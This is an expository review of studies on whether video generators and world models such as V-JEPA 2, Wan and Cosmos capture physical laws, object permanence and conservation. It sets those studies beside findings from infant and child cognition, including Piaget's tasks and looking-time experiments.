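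The study was designed to compare two explanations for failures with unusual values. A generator might drift towards a single default, such as Earth's gravity of 9.8 metres per second squared, or it might stick at the nearest familiar value, as a simple form of case-based generalisation predicts. If the requested gravity is 25 and the familiar range ends at 15, the first explanation predicts a value closer to 9.8 and the second predicts 15.

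Neither explanation fitted. In many cases, the value depended on the random seed, which sets the noise a diffusion model starts from. With one seed, CogVideoX produced a gravity of about 11.4 whether the request was for 5, 7, 9.8, 12 or 15. With another, it produced about 7.1 for all of them. Of the 18 combinations of generator and physical quantity, eight gave enough usable clips to compare the explanations, and in five of those the seed clearly determined the result. A ball falling under a gravity of 11.4 can look natural, so a viewer who didn't know the requested value would have no reason to suspect an error.

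This failure differs from the one in Kang's simulator because gravity didn't follow the request even at ordinary values. It is also consistent with a looser kind of imitation, in which each seed leads the model to a different familiar motion, but Khanbayov and Kurban didn't test that. Their evidence is also limited. Ten of the 18 pairings produced no clip with motion clear enough to measure, in some cases because the clips were too short, and LTX-Video mostly left the falling object near its starting point. The generators were not the newest, and the simple drawn scenes probably looked unlike most of their training videos.

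*PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten generators, including newer ones, on more realistic scenes. The researchers simulated 20 everyday interactions, such as a book sliding into a can, with gravity ranging from the Moon's 1.62 m/s² to 24 m/s². They gave each generator a starting picture and a prompt that stated the physical values. They then estimated the gravity, friction and starting speed in the generated clips by replaying each scene in the simulator with many different values and choosing those that best matched the motion.

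The lowest error from any generator was 73.5% for gravity, 68.7% for friction and 53.5% for starting speed. The procedure's own errors on correct simulated clips were 3.6%, 1.4% and 1.1%. Clips with higher requested gravity did not reliably show higher gravity. The rank correlation between requested and measured gravity, which would be 1 if the order were always right, ran from −0.13 to 0.16 across the ten generators, compared with 0.77 on correct clips. When the prompt specified the Moon, a clip from MiniMax-H3, the most accurate generator for gravity, matched a gravity of 11.8, stronger than Earth's.

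The researchers also chose pairs of conditions on either side of a threshold where the outcome changes. In one pair, only the faster of two books knocks a can onto a shelf. No generator got both outcomes right in more than 42% of the pairs that could be judged, even though many prompts described the outcome. When the prompts left it out, the highest success rate was 12%. Generators often produced the right outcome with the wrong physics. Of 2,385 gravity measurements, 929 came from clips that showed the correct event but had a large error in gravity.

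Training one of the generators on their simulated clips reduced its errors, including on four kinds of interaction that it hadn't trained on, where its gravity error fell from 140% to between 40% and 69%, depending on the version. Those four kinds involved no new objects or ranges of values, so this is a success with new combinations, like the one in Kang's falling-object scenes. It doesn't show that the generator can handle gravity values outside the training range.

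Both studies relied mainly on text to convey the physics. A generator could be good at continuing motion and still fail to depict "gravity is 1.62", since few captions on the internet state such values. Khanbayov and Kurban made one small check using frames instead of text. DynamiCrafter still didn't follow the gravity those frames implied, and its objects hardly fell.

### A case where pretrained generators do extrapolate

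The best evidence against pure imitation comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*. They added a small set of weights to each of six pretrained generators and trained those weights on 5,206 simulated clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Each generator receives the ceiling's motion and must predict how the lamp swings. In training, it was scored only on how well its output matched the clips, with no term for any physical law. Before this training, none of the six produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases. Afterwards, the most accurate generator, Wan, placed the lamp to within 18.7 millimetres on average in unseen cases, which is less than one pixel.

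A swinging object behaves like a pendulum. The time T for one full swing is approximately

$$T \approx 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{L}{g}}\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16}\right)$$

where L is the effective length, g is gravity and θ₀ is the largest angle of the swing in radians. The lamps in training had effective lengths from 0.81 to 1.51 metres. The researchers tested lengths of 0.70 and 1.76. For small swings, a 1.76-metre pendulum takes about 2.66 seconds, while a model that copied the longest lamp in training would take about 2.47.

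In every test, the video generators Wan, Hunyuan and Helios produced swings that implied a length beyond the correct end of the training range. Cosmos did so in at least 33 of 36 tests. Wan's typical error in length was at most 6.3%, although the nearest training lengths were 14% to 17% away. The generators also took the length from the picture, even when the researchers supplied a wrong length as a number.

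The term with θ₀ makes wide swings slower, so a 60-degree swing takes about 7% longer than a 10-degree one. Only 1% of the two-second stretches in training showed swings beyond 45 degrees, yet five of the six generators reproduced the slowing after seeing two seconds of a true swing. To check that they hadn't copied the timing from those two seconds, the researchers substituted a swing whose timing didn't depend on its width, and most of the slowing remained.

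Pretraining seems to be part of the reason these generators extrapolated when Kang's models didn't. The researchers trained two models from scratch on the same lamp clips, and these had about half Wan's error on similar cases. But they went beyond the training lengths in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, while Wan did so in all 36. When the scene had three objects, the two models trained from scratch merged them into one in the centre, where the lamp was in every training clip. A low error on familiar cases is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do with unfamiliar ones.

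The tests were also easier in one respect, because the longest pendulum was 17% longer than any in training, whereas the fastest balls in Kang's tests were 50% faster than any in training. Stable Video Diffusion was pretrained but still failed on unfamiliar speeds. It is an older generator, learned a different task, and was trained for much longer after pretraining. Any of these might explain the difference, but no experiment has separated their effects.

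The type of motion also matters. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) tested video models that take actions as input, which makes them closer to what a robot needs. Outside the training range, the similarity between predicted and true frames hardly changed for pushing a cube, but it dropped more for particles, deformable materials and systems with many joints. The cube score may overstate the models' accuracy, because most of the frame stays the same even if the cube is slightly out of place.

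### Three places where a prediction can fail

Wrong motions that look identical on screen can come from different failures in the generator. Its network may not represent the relevant quantity at all, or may represent it but not use it to generate the motion. The generator may also start correctly and lose the quantity as the rollout continues.

Large generators seem to represent many of the basic physical quantities. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* took videos with known physics, ran the diffusion process backwards from clip to noise, and recorded the network's internal states. On clips of Kang's parabolic motion, simple probes recovered a ball's starting speed with an R² (where 1 is a perfect fit) of 0.88 for one generator and at least 0.99 for two others. Probes for whether a clip was physically plausible scored 81% on average with the best generator, against 71% for a version of V-JEPA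 2. On a newer set of realistic scenes with moving cameras, every model fell to between about 55% and 68%.

Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, studied larger versions of such generators. They added noise to simulated clips of rolling, colliding and flying balls, ran each noisy clip through the network once, and trained probes on the result. The probes could recover speed, direction, total momentum and gravity. The information was concentrated at the ball's position, where probes using 1% to 2% of the network's image patches did better than probes using the whole frame. The gravity probe could work from a single time step inside the network. A single picture doesn't show how fast something accelerates, so the network must combine information across frames. For one of the three generators, Open-Sora, the probes couldn't recover the angle at which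 balls approached each other.

In both studies, the network processed a version of an existing clip, so the probes show that it can extract speed or gravity from motion it is given, which is easier than producing the right motion from a picture. Neither study found the correct value inside a network while it was generating a faulty clip, so the experiments don't establish that these generators represent the right physics internally but draw the wrong motion. Kneifl and colleagues also point out that their probes find physical states, such as a speed, and don't test whether the network follows the laws that connect one state to the next.

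Kneifl and colleagues tested whether the generators use what they represent by taking clips in which a ball would roll left and pushing the network's internal signal for direction towards "right". Some of the balls then rolled right in all three generators. Pushing the signal towards "left" never made a ball roll right. Asking for a rightward roll in the prompt reversed 30% of the balls in one generator but only 1.7% and 4% in the others, so the internal signal had more influence than the prompt. Direction was the only quantity they managed to control this way, and it is still unknown whether the internal values for speed or gravity affect the output.

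A generator can also fail to apply a regularity it has learned because it starts from the wrong state. A pendulum's future depends on both its position and its velocity, and a single picture shows only the position. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, when Hunyuan was given one picture of an object held out at 60 degrees, it left the object hanging there, as if there were no gravity. When it was given two seconds of a true swing ending in the same position, it continued the swing and got the slowing right. Only Wan reproduced the slowing from a single picture, and only with three of four seeds. At 10 or 20 degrees, close to how the lamps hung in training, all six generators nearly always made the object swing.

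Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, describe another way generation can go wrong early. They followed a small version of Wan as it generated a basketball falling and bouncing. Each frame at first contained several possible positions for the ball, but had settled on one by about the fifth of 50 denoising steps. If some frames settled early on an impossible position, they pulled the ball in neighbouring frames towards it, because the network gives more weight to patches that are close together. Weakening this preference made the motion more realistic. The starting noise may have a similar influence in *PhysWeep*, where the seed fixed the gravity, but that study used other generators and nobody has checked the link.

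Errors also build up after a good start. The earthquake clips last 12 seconds, but the generators produce them two seconds at a time, starting each stretch from the last two seconds of their own output. If the lamp is slightly late at the end of one stretch, the next starts late too. Friction slows a real lamp's swing so gradually that it removes only 2% to 4% of such an error in two seconds, so the average error grows almost in proportion to the number of stretches. When the researchers replaced the generated frames with true ones at each boundary, 61% to 76% of the later error disappeared. Keeping fewer new frames each time also made the swing in Wan's clips die away up to twice as fast.

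In a further test with a block rocking on the floor, the generator reproduced less than a third of the speed that the block should lose at each impact, and still less than half when it was given true frames. The compressed video still contained the impact, so the error arose during generation. The researchers suggest that brief events give a model less to learn from than a swing that repeats throughout the clip.

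Kang and colleagues measured only the models' output, so their results don't show where the error arises. The opening frames show the ball's speed, the compressed video preserves it, and inside the training range the models keep the ball at the right speed to the end of the clip. At speed 5, which is outside that range, a model might represent the ball as slower than it is, or it might represent the speed correctly and still generate a slower ball. An engineer who probes a robot's latent state for the speed of a rolling cup would catch the first error, but the second would appear only in the predicted path.

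## Do people and models keep track of objects they cannot see?

A model can use new video frames to correct a wrong prediction about a visible ball, but not about a ball behind a screen. Psychologists have studied infants' expectations about hidden objects for decades, and their two main methods produced conflicting results.

### Searching and looking in infancy

The psychologist Jean Piaget hid objects from infants and watched whether they searched. Young infants usually don't search, even when they can make the movement needed to uncover the object. Spelke, Katz and colleagues (1994), in *Early knowledge of object motion*, report that infants who have begun to search often reach, deliberately and repeatedly, towards places the object couldn't have got to. If infants search where they think an object is, they must start life without object permanence.

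Other researchers measured how long infants look, which takes much less skill. A 1985 study by Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman concluded that five-month-olds already expect a hidden object to go on existing. Spelke's later experiments worked like this:

1. The infant watches an object move behind a screen. The experimenter removes the screen, and the object is in a place that it could have reached.
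2. The experimenter repeats this until the infant looks for less time.
3. A change to the scene, such as a surface in the object's path, makes the familiar place impossible to reach.
4. The infant sees two outcomes in turn. In one, the object is in the familiar but impossible place. In the other, it is in a new but possible place.

Four-month-olds looked longer when a falling object turned up below a surface that should have stopped it than when it turned up above the surface. Infants aged two and a half months also looked longer when a rolling object turned up on the far side of a barrier.

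Longer looking could mean only that an outcome is new or eye-catching. The procedure guards against novelty by making the impossible outcome the familiar one. A control group saw the same final displays after events in which nothing impossible happened, to test whether the displays themselves were eye-catching. Garrido and colleagues caution that repeated showings only partly rule out such low-level explanations.

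Some infants look longer at an impossible outcome but don't search for a hidden object. Spelke and colleagues argue that actions are a poor guide to what infants know. By two months, infants can follow a smoothly moving object with their eyes, and from about four months they reach ahead of it, but they don't usually search for it once it is hidden. If infants' actions reflected what they know, they would expect smooth motion before they expect a hidden object to follow a continuous path.

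The looking experiments found the reverse. Infants of 6 and 10 months expected a hidden object's path to be connected and unobstructed. Infants of 4 and 6 months gave no sign of expecting it to be smooth, and at 8 and 10 months that expectation was still weak. But when Baillargeon showed 4- and 6-month-olds a wagon that rolled behind a screen and out again, they looked longer when a barrier behind the screen stood in line with the wagon's path than when it stood to one side. This suggests they expected the wagon to keep going straight, although its brightly coloured track may have shown them where it would go.

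The two methods may also require different abilities. Looking longer only requires an infant to register a mismatch after the screen is removed, whereas searching requires it to use the object's position while the object is still hidden. The same distinction applies to video models, and most tests of them measure only the ability to register a mismatch.

Adults seem to keep the early expectation of continuity. Spelke and colleagues found no published case in which someone drew a ball's path with a gap in it or through another object. Many people in those studies wrongly drew balls curving out of tubes, but they misjudged only how the ball moves and still assumed that it persisted.

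### V-JEPA's score on IntPhys

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes modelled on the infant experiments. The model's prediction error was higher for the impossible video in 98% of pairs, compared with 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, two other test sets. On permanence alone, a smaller version averaged 86% on IntPhys, 71% on GRASP and 72% on InfLevel, while untrained networks scored between 51% and 54%. The researchers concluded that a network can learn such expectations from video, without the core principles that Spelke and colleagues think guide infants from the start.

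These scores depend on the testing procedure. *Time-JEPA* (2026) tested the original V-JEPA with fixed settings and reports only 56.5% on GRASP's permanence pairs. Further training raised this to 65.9% with video alone and to 70.1% with video and physical measurements over time.

IntPhys also contains a clue, unrelated to physics, that shows which clips are impossible. Its makers built the impossible clips by joining the start of one possible clip to the end of another, so that one object might become two behind a screen. Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* that the two halves carry slightly different image noise, by about one or two levels of grey out of 255. The noise changes at the join, sometimes seconds before the screen falls and reveals the impossible result. They wrote a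 detector that finds the frame where two paired clips first differ and picks the clip whose background changes more. It uses no information about objects or motion, yet it got 99.8% of 6,480 pairs right.

The researchers then removed the noise difference and retested several models, including their own AVJ-WM, which learns from video with sound. V-JEPA 2 comes in three sizes, called ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-g from smallest to largest, and V-JEPA 2.1 is its successor. The last column is for a newer, harder test.

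| Model | IntPhys, original | IntPhys, repaired | Repaired, permanence only | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 ViT-L | 70.3% | 58.4% | 59.5% | 52.6% |
| V-JEPA 2 ViT-H | 87.3% | 69.4% | 72.2% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 ViT-g | 64.3% | 64.7% | 67.3% | 51.8% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 92.4% | 64.6% | 58.4% | 47.2% |
| AVJ-WM | 99.4% | 70.8% | 66.4% | 49.0% |

Guessing would score 50%, so these models still respond to some violations of permanence, though much less reliably than the highest original scores implied. The comparison has no repaired score for the first V-JEPA, so it is unclear how much of its 98% would remain. The untrained networks could not have exposed the flaw, probably because such faint noise stands out only once a network predicts the background well.

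### Longer occlusions in realistic scenes

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is the harder test, with photorealistic scenes, longer occlusions and some moving cameras. Each scene has four clips, which combine two set-ups with the same two endings. For example, a ball can roll straight on if its path is clear but not if a brick blocks it, so the ending alone doesn't show whether a clip is possible. Raters first watched ten possible clips to get used to the simulator. Three of them then rated the plausibility of each of the 1,416 clips, and the majority view counted.

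People were right 96.4% of the time on the main set. On object permanence, they scored 100% with a fixed camera and 99% with a moving one. Their lowest score, 90%, was for judging whether an object had kept its shape and structure while the camera moved. They scored 92% on a separate set of realistic scenes with distracting objects. On the original IntPhys, however, Garrido and colleagues found that both people and V-JEPA did worse when the impossible event happened behind a screen, so adults can miss changes that happen out of sight.

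V-JEPA 2 scored highest of the video prediction models that Bordes and colleagues tested, at 57.5%, but this was its best result from many runs with different settings. When Villar-Corrales and colleagues chose the settings on separate practice clips, no video prediction model did better than guessing. The models also had an easier task than people, because they were scored on which clip of a pair they predicted less accurately, while people judged each clip on its own.

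General-purpose models that answer questions about video have improved quickly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best in the original study, scored 55.6%. Villar-Corrales and colleagues cite 77.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 74.6% for Gemini-4 Argon, both judging single clips. These models see the whole clip before judging it, but a robot that plans ahead needs a prediction before the object reappears.

Some video models that fail the surprise test still contain information that helps distinguish possible clips from impossible ones. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* trained probes on labelled IntPhys 2 clips. It counted a scene as correct only if both possible clips ranked above both impossible ones, which would happen by chance one time in six. The best probe got 74% of scenes right using VideoMAE, a model that learns by reconstructing missing pixels, and 66% using V-JEPA 2. The test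 set had only 51 scenes.

A lack of memory doesn't fully explain the failures either. Villar-Corrales and colleagues showed AVJ-WM a scene, then 48 seconds of other footage, then the scene again. It predicted four seconds ahead 8.4% more accurately than when it had not seen the scene before, but it still scored at chance on IntPhys 2.

Video generators can visibly lose track of hidden objects. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) describes how Seedance 2.5 makes hidden objects disappear and generates them again when the screen moves away. In *WorldBench*, Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Cosmos generators continue simulated clips and measured how well each object overlapped with its true position, where 1 is a perfect match. Scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 for scenes with columns and from 0.14 to 0.21 for scenes with two bouncing balls. Both scenarios were designed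 to test permanence, but the scores partly reflect errors in motion, because a ball that reappears in the wrong place also lowers the overlap.

### What a surprise score can miss

A model's prediction error can depend more on how an object moves than on whether the motion is possible. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, simulated a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each setting, the sphere either stopped at platform height or kept falling. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the sphere stopped, whether or not there was a platform. With a platform, the error was therefore lower when the sphere did the impossible and fell through it. This experiment tested solidity, but the permanence scores are based on the same kind of measurement.

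*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports a similar problem with magic tricks. V-JEPA 2's error rose with the amount of motion in the video and, beyond that, was unrelated to the moments that people rated as surprising. Xie and Alanwar therefore designed a test that reads the model's prediction for the hidden area before anything reappears.

### The belief probe

Xie and Alanwar call their test a belief probe. They apply it to V-JEPA 2 without changing the model, using simple rendered clips of a ball rolling along a row:

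1. They render two versions of a clip, which are identical up to a certain frame. After that frame, the ball keeps rolling in the "present" world and is gone in the "absent" world. The two worlds differ only in the strip along which the ball would travel.
2. They remove this strip from the model's input from that frame on, so nothing in the input shows which world it came from.
3. The predictor fills in the representation of the missing strip, using the rest of the clip.
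4. The encoder computes the representation of the same strip in each complete world.
5. For each 0.27-second step, they check which of the two representations the prediction is closer to at the ball's expected position.

They do this for 60 scenes and report the share in which the prediction is closer to the world with the ball. This is a proportion of scenes, not a probability that the model assigns. They also compute a signed distance,

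$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{z} - z_{\text{absent}}\rVert_1 - \lVert \hat{z} - z_{\text{present}}\rVert_1}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}}\rVert_1}$$

where ẑ is the predicted representation and the vertical bars stand for the distance between two representations. A positive e means that the prediction is closer to the world with the ball. If the prediction is 12 units from the absent world and 8 from the present one, and the two worlds are 10 units apart, e is 0.4.

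A prediction could land on the "present" side by accident. To measure this bias, the researchers ran the same procedure on clips in which no ball ever appeared. They also scored a plain copy of the last visible view, which shows what a model could achieve by freezing the picture. For ViT-H, the ball counted as present in these shares of scenes:

| Seconds since the ball was last visible | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 2.93 |
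|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% | 0% |
| Moving ball, control with no ball | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Moving ball, copy of last view | 98% | 100% | 92% | 58% | 8% |
| Stationary ball | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% | 25% |
| Stationary ball, control with no ball | 67% | 23% | 7% | 0% | 2% |
| Stationary ball, copy of last view | 92% | 80% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The moving ball disappears from the prediction within a single step. It disappears as quickly with ViT-L and ViT-g, so a larger model doesn't help. These two models also do worse with the stationary ball. From half a second on, their predictions still contain it in 16% and 13% of scenes on average, compared with 41% for ViT-H.

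The encoder isn't the cause, because a simple probe finds the ball in its output every time the ball is in view, even if the ball's radius is only four pixels. After a box closed over the ball and moved on, a probe on the encoder's representation of the box could still tell whether the ball was inside, with 91% to 100% accuracy for the next 3.5 seconds. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, so it can use the frames that show the ball going in.

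The predictor receives the same frames but makes little use of them. When the moving box opened after half a second, the prediction was closer to the world with the ball than to the one without it in only 5% of scenes. When the box opened after two seconds, this was true in none. With a box that stayed still, the share never rose above 17%.

Some information about the ball survives even though the share is 0%. Between the first two steps for the moving ball, e only fell from +0.014 to −0.030, while the control with no ball stood at −0.094. Xie and Alanwar also measured how far the prediction lay along the line from the absent world to the present one. After half a second, it was 29% of the way beyond the control, compared with 73% for the copied view. This trace fades slowly and is specific to the ball's position. However, a planner that compared the prediction with the two possible worlds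 would nearly always treat the ball as gone.

The result also depends on how much of the scene is visible. V-JEPA 2's training hides about 90% of each clip, in blocks that cover the same place in every frame, while the main test hides only a strip. When the researchers hid a block ahead of the ball in every frame, along with 90% of the remaining surroundings, ViT-H kept track of the moving ball for 1.1 seconds. The other two model sizes still lost track of it within 0.3 seconds.

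Xie and Alanwar suggest that when there is plenty of background around the gap, the predictor fills it in from neighbouring areas of the same frame instead of using the ball's earlier positions. Consistent with this, showing the model the ball again in the last four frames changed the prediction only in the step next to them. They haven't shown that the masking used in training causes this. Most of the scene is usually visible to a robot's camera, so the main test is probably closer to what a planner would face.

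Two other kinds of model also have trouble keeping track of hidden objects. VideoMAE's large version kept track of the biggest ball for 0.3 seconds, and its smaller versions didn't keep track of it at all. Cosmos-Predict1-4B predicts video codes in order, so the researchers measured the probability it assigned to the ball reappearing when a box opened. When the box was stationary, this probability was higher than in a control in 97% of scenes after about one second and in 87% after two. When the box moved, the figures were 53% and 23%.

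Cosmos's results depend heavily on the control. When the control was a box that never held a ball, Cosmos seemed to keep track of the ball in the moving box in at least 90% of scenes. The figures of 53% and 23% come from a stricter control, in which a ball leaves the frame just as the box closes. Cosmos's predictions apparently reflected a ball somewhere in the scene, not specifically in the box. The test used only 30 scenes per condition, at a lower resolution than Cosmos was built for.

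### What training changes

V-JEPA 2's predictor can learn to keep track of a hidden ball. Xie and Alanwar trained the ViT-H model's predictor for 3,000 more steps on rendered scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. For a ball in a moving box, the share of scenes in which the ball counted as present rose from at most 5% to 100% at every delay up to 2.93 seconds. Both controls stayed at 0%. The same program rendered the training and test scenes, so a high score is unsurprising. With backgrounds from natural video, the share was between 85% and 97%.

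But this training makes the predictor expect a ball too rigidly. In a test where the last frames showed that there was no ball, it still filled one in for 65% to 100% of scenes up to 1.6 seconds. A planner that relied on such a predictor might steer around an obstacle that isn't there.

Training on real video can also help. After 16,000 more steps with V-JEPA's usual type of mask, ViT-L kept track of a hidden moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, though it still lost most stationary ones. When the training mixed in other types of mask, it kept track of the stationary ball but tended to predict that a moving ball had stopped where it was last seen. Predicting in latent space therefore doesn't prevent a model from keeping track of hidden objects, but what it retains about them depends on its training.

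The container training also raised ViT-H's score on the original IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%, which looks like a benefit of learning about hidden objects. To check, the researchers tried three other versions of the training: one without the part in which the predictor had to fill in the opened box, one in which nothing moved, and one in which objects jumped to random places in every frame. None of the three resulting models reliably predicted that a ball would stay in a closed box.

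| Further training of ViT-H | IntPhys, two-frame rule | IntPhys, minimum rule | Moving ball present after 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 70.0% | 3% |
| Objects move normally | 94.3% | 93.3% | 88% |
| Nothing moves | 93.8% | 90.6% | 18% |
| Objects jump at random | 88.7% | 91.0% | 58% |

Under the two-frame rule, the model is given two frames before each prediction, and the score uses its average surprise. The minimum rule uses the lowest surprise across several lengths of preceding video. Under the two-frame rule, training with jumping objects gives nearly half of the full gain, even though those objects never stay put or follow a path. Much of the improvement may therefore come simply from adapting to rendered scenes. A model trained without motion scores almost as high as one trained with normal motion, but it is far worse at keeping track of a moving ball. Under the minimum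 rule, it scores no better than a model trained with jumping objects.

A model's IntPhys score can also fall while it gets better at keeping track of hidden objects. In another experiment, the researchers trained both the encoder and the predictor on clips of real hands closing over a coin. On eight new clips, the model predicted a coin when the hand had closed over one, and no coin when someone had first taken it away or had never shown one. Its IntPhys score dropped to 27% and 31% in two runs, well below chance.

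An IntPhys score, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence about whether a model keeps track of hidden objects. Xie and Alanwar also used the original clips, because the repaired version came out a month later, so some of the gains might reflect greater sensitivity to the joins between clips.

Every test scene for the probe came from one rendering program and showed a ball moving at a single speed, except the coin clips, for which the researchers added the coins digitally. They have not run the two-world test on real video of objects going out of sight. They also didn't probe V-JEPA 2-AC, the version that robots use for planning. Its predictor was trained separately and may keep track of hidden objects better or worse than the ones they tested.

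## Do people and models keep number, identity and amount constant?

A predictor can correctly predict that a hidden object still exists and still get other things about it wrong. It may predict that one ball goes behind a screen and two come out, or that a red ball comes out blue. In people, too, object permanence develops separately from conservation of number and amount. Children search for hidden toys years before they can say that spreading out a row of coins leaves the number unchanged.

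### Children, infants and adults

In Piaget's test of number, a child agrees that two matching rows of counters have the same number. The experimenter spreads out one row and asks again. Young children typically say the longer row now has more. In the liquid version, the experimenter pours juice from a wide glass into a narrow one, and the child says the narrow glass has more because the juice stands higher. Children usually pass the counter test at about six or seven and the liquid test a little later. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that children solve such tasks almost perfectly by late childhood.

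James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson argued in 1974 that the questioning misleads children, because an adult who changes something on purpose and then repeats a question seems to want a new answer. In their version, a "naughty" teddy bear messed up the row as if by accident, and many more four- to six-year-olds then said the number was the same. But Chris Moore and Douglas Frye reported in 1986 that when the bear really did add or remove a counter, children did worse than when an adult did it openly. The bear may have distracted them from the row. A test in which "the same" is always the right answer can't distinguish a child who understands the change from one who missed it.

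In a 1992 study of five-month-olds, Karen Wynn measured how long they looked at a scene instead of asking questions. Each infant saw one doll, a screen hid it, and a hand placed a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, infants looked longer if there was only one doll. If the scene began with two dolls and the hand took one away, they looked longer when two remained, so a preference for more or fewer dolls can't explain both results. Some laboratories have failed to repeat the result, but a 2017 meta-analysis of 12 studies found a modest, reliable effect. Psychologists still disagree about whether it shows arithmetic, because an infant who keeps track of each hidden doll separately would react the same way without any idea of number.

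Infants seem to keep track of how many objects there are before they keep track of which ones. In one replication of Wynn's study, the experimenters secretly swapped one doll for a different character, and five-month-olds reacted to a wrong number but not to the swap. Fei Xu and Susan Carey found something similar in 1996 when they showed infants two different objects emerging one at a time from behind a screen, then removed the screen to reveal only one. Twelve-month-olds looked longer at this outcome, but ten-month-olds generally didn't.

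Adults pass Piaget's pouring test but still misjudge liquids. Many draw the water in a tilted glass with a tilted surface, and people tend to think that a tall container holds more than a short one of equal volume. They also misjudge when a glass will pour. If a straight-sided glass has width w and the water stands a distance d below the rim, the water reaches the rim at an angle θ given by

$$\tan\theta = \frac{2d}{w}$$

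as long as it still covers the bottom. With the water 4 cm below the rim, a glass 6 cm wide pours at about 53 degrees and one 10 cm wide at about 39. Daniel Schwartz and Tamara Black reported in 1999 that most people got this comparison wrong when asked. But when people closed their eyes and tilted a glass until the imagined water reached the rim, they usually tilted the narrow one farther, which is correct. Their actions were again more accurate than their answers, as in the pendulum experiments.

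### Piaget's tasks for vision-language models

Vision-language models take pictures and text as input and answer in text, so researchers can ask them nearly the same questions they ask children. *Vision Language Models Know Law of Conservation without Understanding More-or-Less* (2024) presented Piaget's tasks as sets of three pictures, showing the scene before, during and after the change. Luo and colleagues made 192 videos in which the number, length, size or volume stays the same. They also made 192 matching videos in which it changes, the kind of control that Moore and Frye had used.

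Each of 112 models received between 3 and 16 frames from each video. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would score 33%. The models' averages ranged from about 20% to 69%, while six people who answered a subset of the questions got 98% right. Models that did better when the quantity stayed the same tended to do worse when it changed. On matched pairs of questions, 82 models got both right less than 10% of the time, while guessing would get both right 11% of the time. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got both right in more than a third of the pairs.

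Much of the bias comes from the wording of the question. With blank white images in place of the frames, 62 of the models answered "the same" more than 70% of the time. With the real frames of an unchanged quantity, they gave that answer only about 60% of the time, so the real frames made them less likely to answer correctly. Showing more frames did not reliably help, and larger models did no better on the unchanged quantities.

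Children who fail go by appearance and say that the amount has changed when it hasn't. Most of these models tend towards nearly the opposite error, answering that the amount is the same even when it has changed. Luo and colleagues looked inside one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and found that when it missed a real change, it gave extra weight to the first frame and was more confident than when it detected a change. The models in this study are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better, as they do on IntPhys 2.

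### WROP: continuing a scene with the right objects

A video generator has to produce objects as well as judge them. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* tests video generators with WROP (World Reasoning with Object Permanence), a set of 150 programs that each render one kind of scene with random variations. Ninety programs test permanence and 60 test solidity. A clip usually lasts five seconds and has its key event in the second half. The model receives the first half and a written description, and has to generate the rest. The researchers animated the motion by hand instead of using a physics engine, so the clips show where each object should end up, but not precisely how fast it should move after a collision.

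The scenes fall into six families. The last column shows how PWM-WROP, a model the researchers trained on WROP, ranked among the 14 models they tested.

| Family | What the continuation should show | Rank of PWM-WROP |
|---|---|---|
| Object passes behind a cover | The same object comes out on the other side | 3 |
| Cover passes in front of still objects | The same objects in the same places | 1 |
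| Object inside a container | The object moves with its container | 3 |
| Barrier with a hole | The object passes only if it fits | 5 |
| Support removed | The object falls at once | 2 |
| Collision | The objects separate, and none merge or vanish | 8 |

The other 13 models were generators from companies and open projects. Twenty people watched the first half of a clip and then two continuations, without knowing which models had made them, and chose the better one. They considered the match with the description, the realism of the motion, and whether objects vanished, appeared, passed through barriers or changed colour, shape or number. The researchers turned 361 of these choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If two models have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that a rater prefers A is

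$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3 tied for first place with 1,724 points, and PWM-WROP came third with 1,680. The confidence intervals of all three overlap. PWM-WROP ranked first among the four models that directly continue a clip. Grok Imagine came second in that group with 1,457 points, so we would expect raters to prefer PWM-WROP to it about 78% of the time.

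The ratings partly reflect what kind of tool each model is. Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3 use the clip as a reference and generate the whole event from scratch. Seven others are editors that repaint the frames they are given, so they can't easily show what happens next. Each model was also in only about 50 comparisons, spread over six families, so its rank within a family is based on very few choices.

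### What the training achieved

The researchers built PWM-WROP, a 16-billion-parameter model, by training NVIDIA's open model Cosmos3-Nano on 1.5 million WROP clips. The test clips were new but came from the same 150 programs as the training clips, so the test was in distribution. It doesn't show how well the model would keep track of objects in a real kitchen, or even in a scene from a new program.

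The study also doesn't measure how much the training helped, because Cosmos3-Nano itself was not among the 14 models. The most similar model tested was Cosmos3 Super, which came eleventh, but the researchers used it as an editor. They acknowledge that differences in architecture may explain part of PWM-WROP's lead. The family ranks suggest that the training worked better for hidden objects than for collisions, both of which a robot arm must handle.

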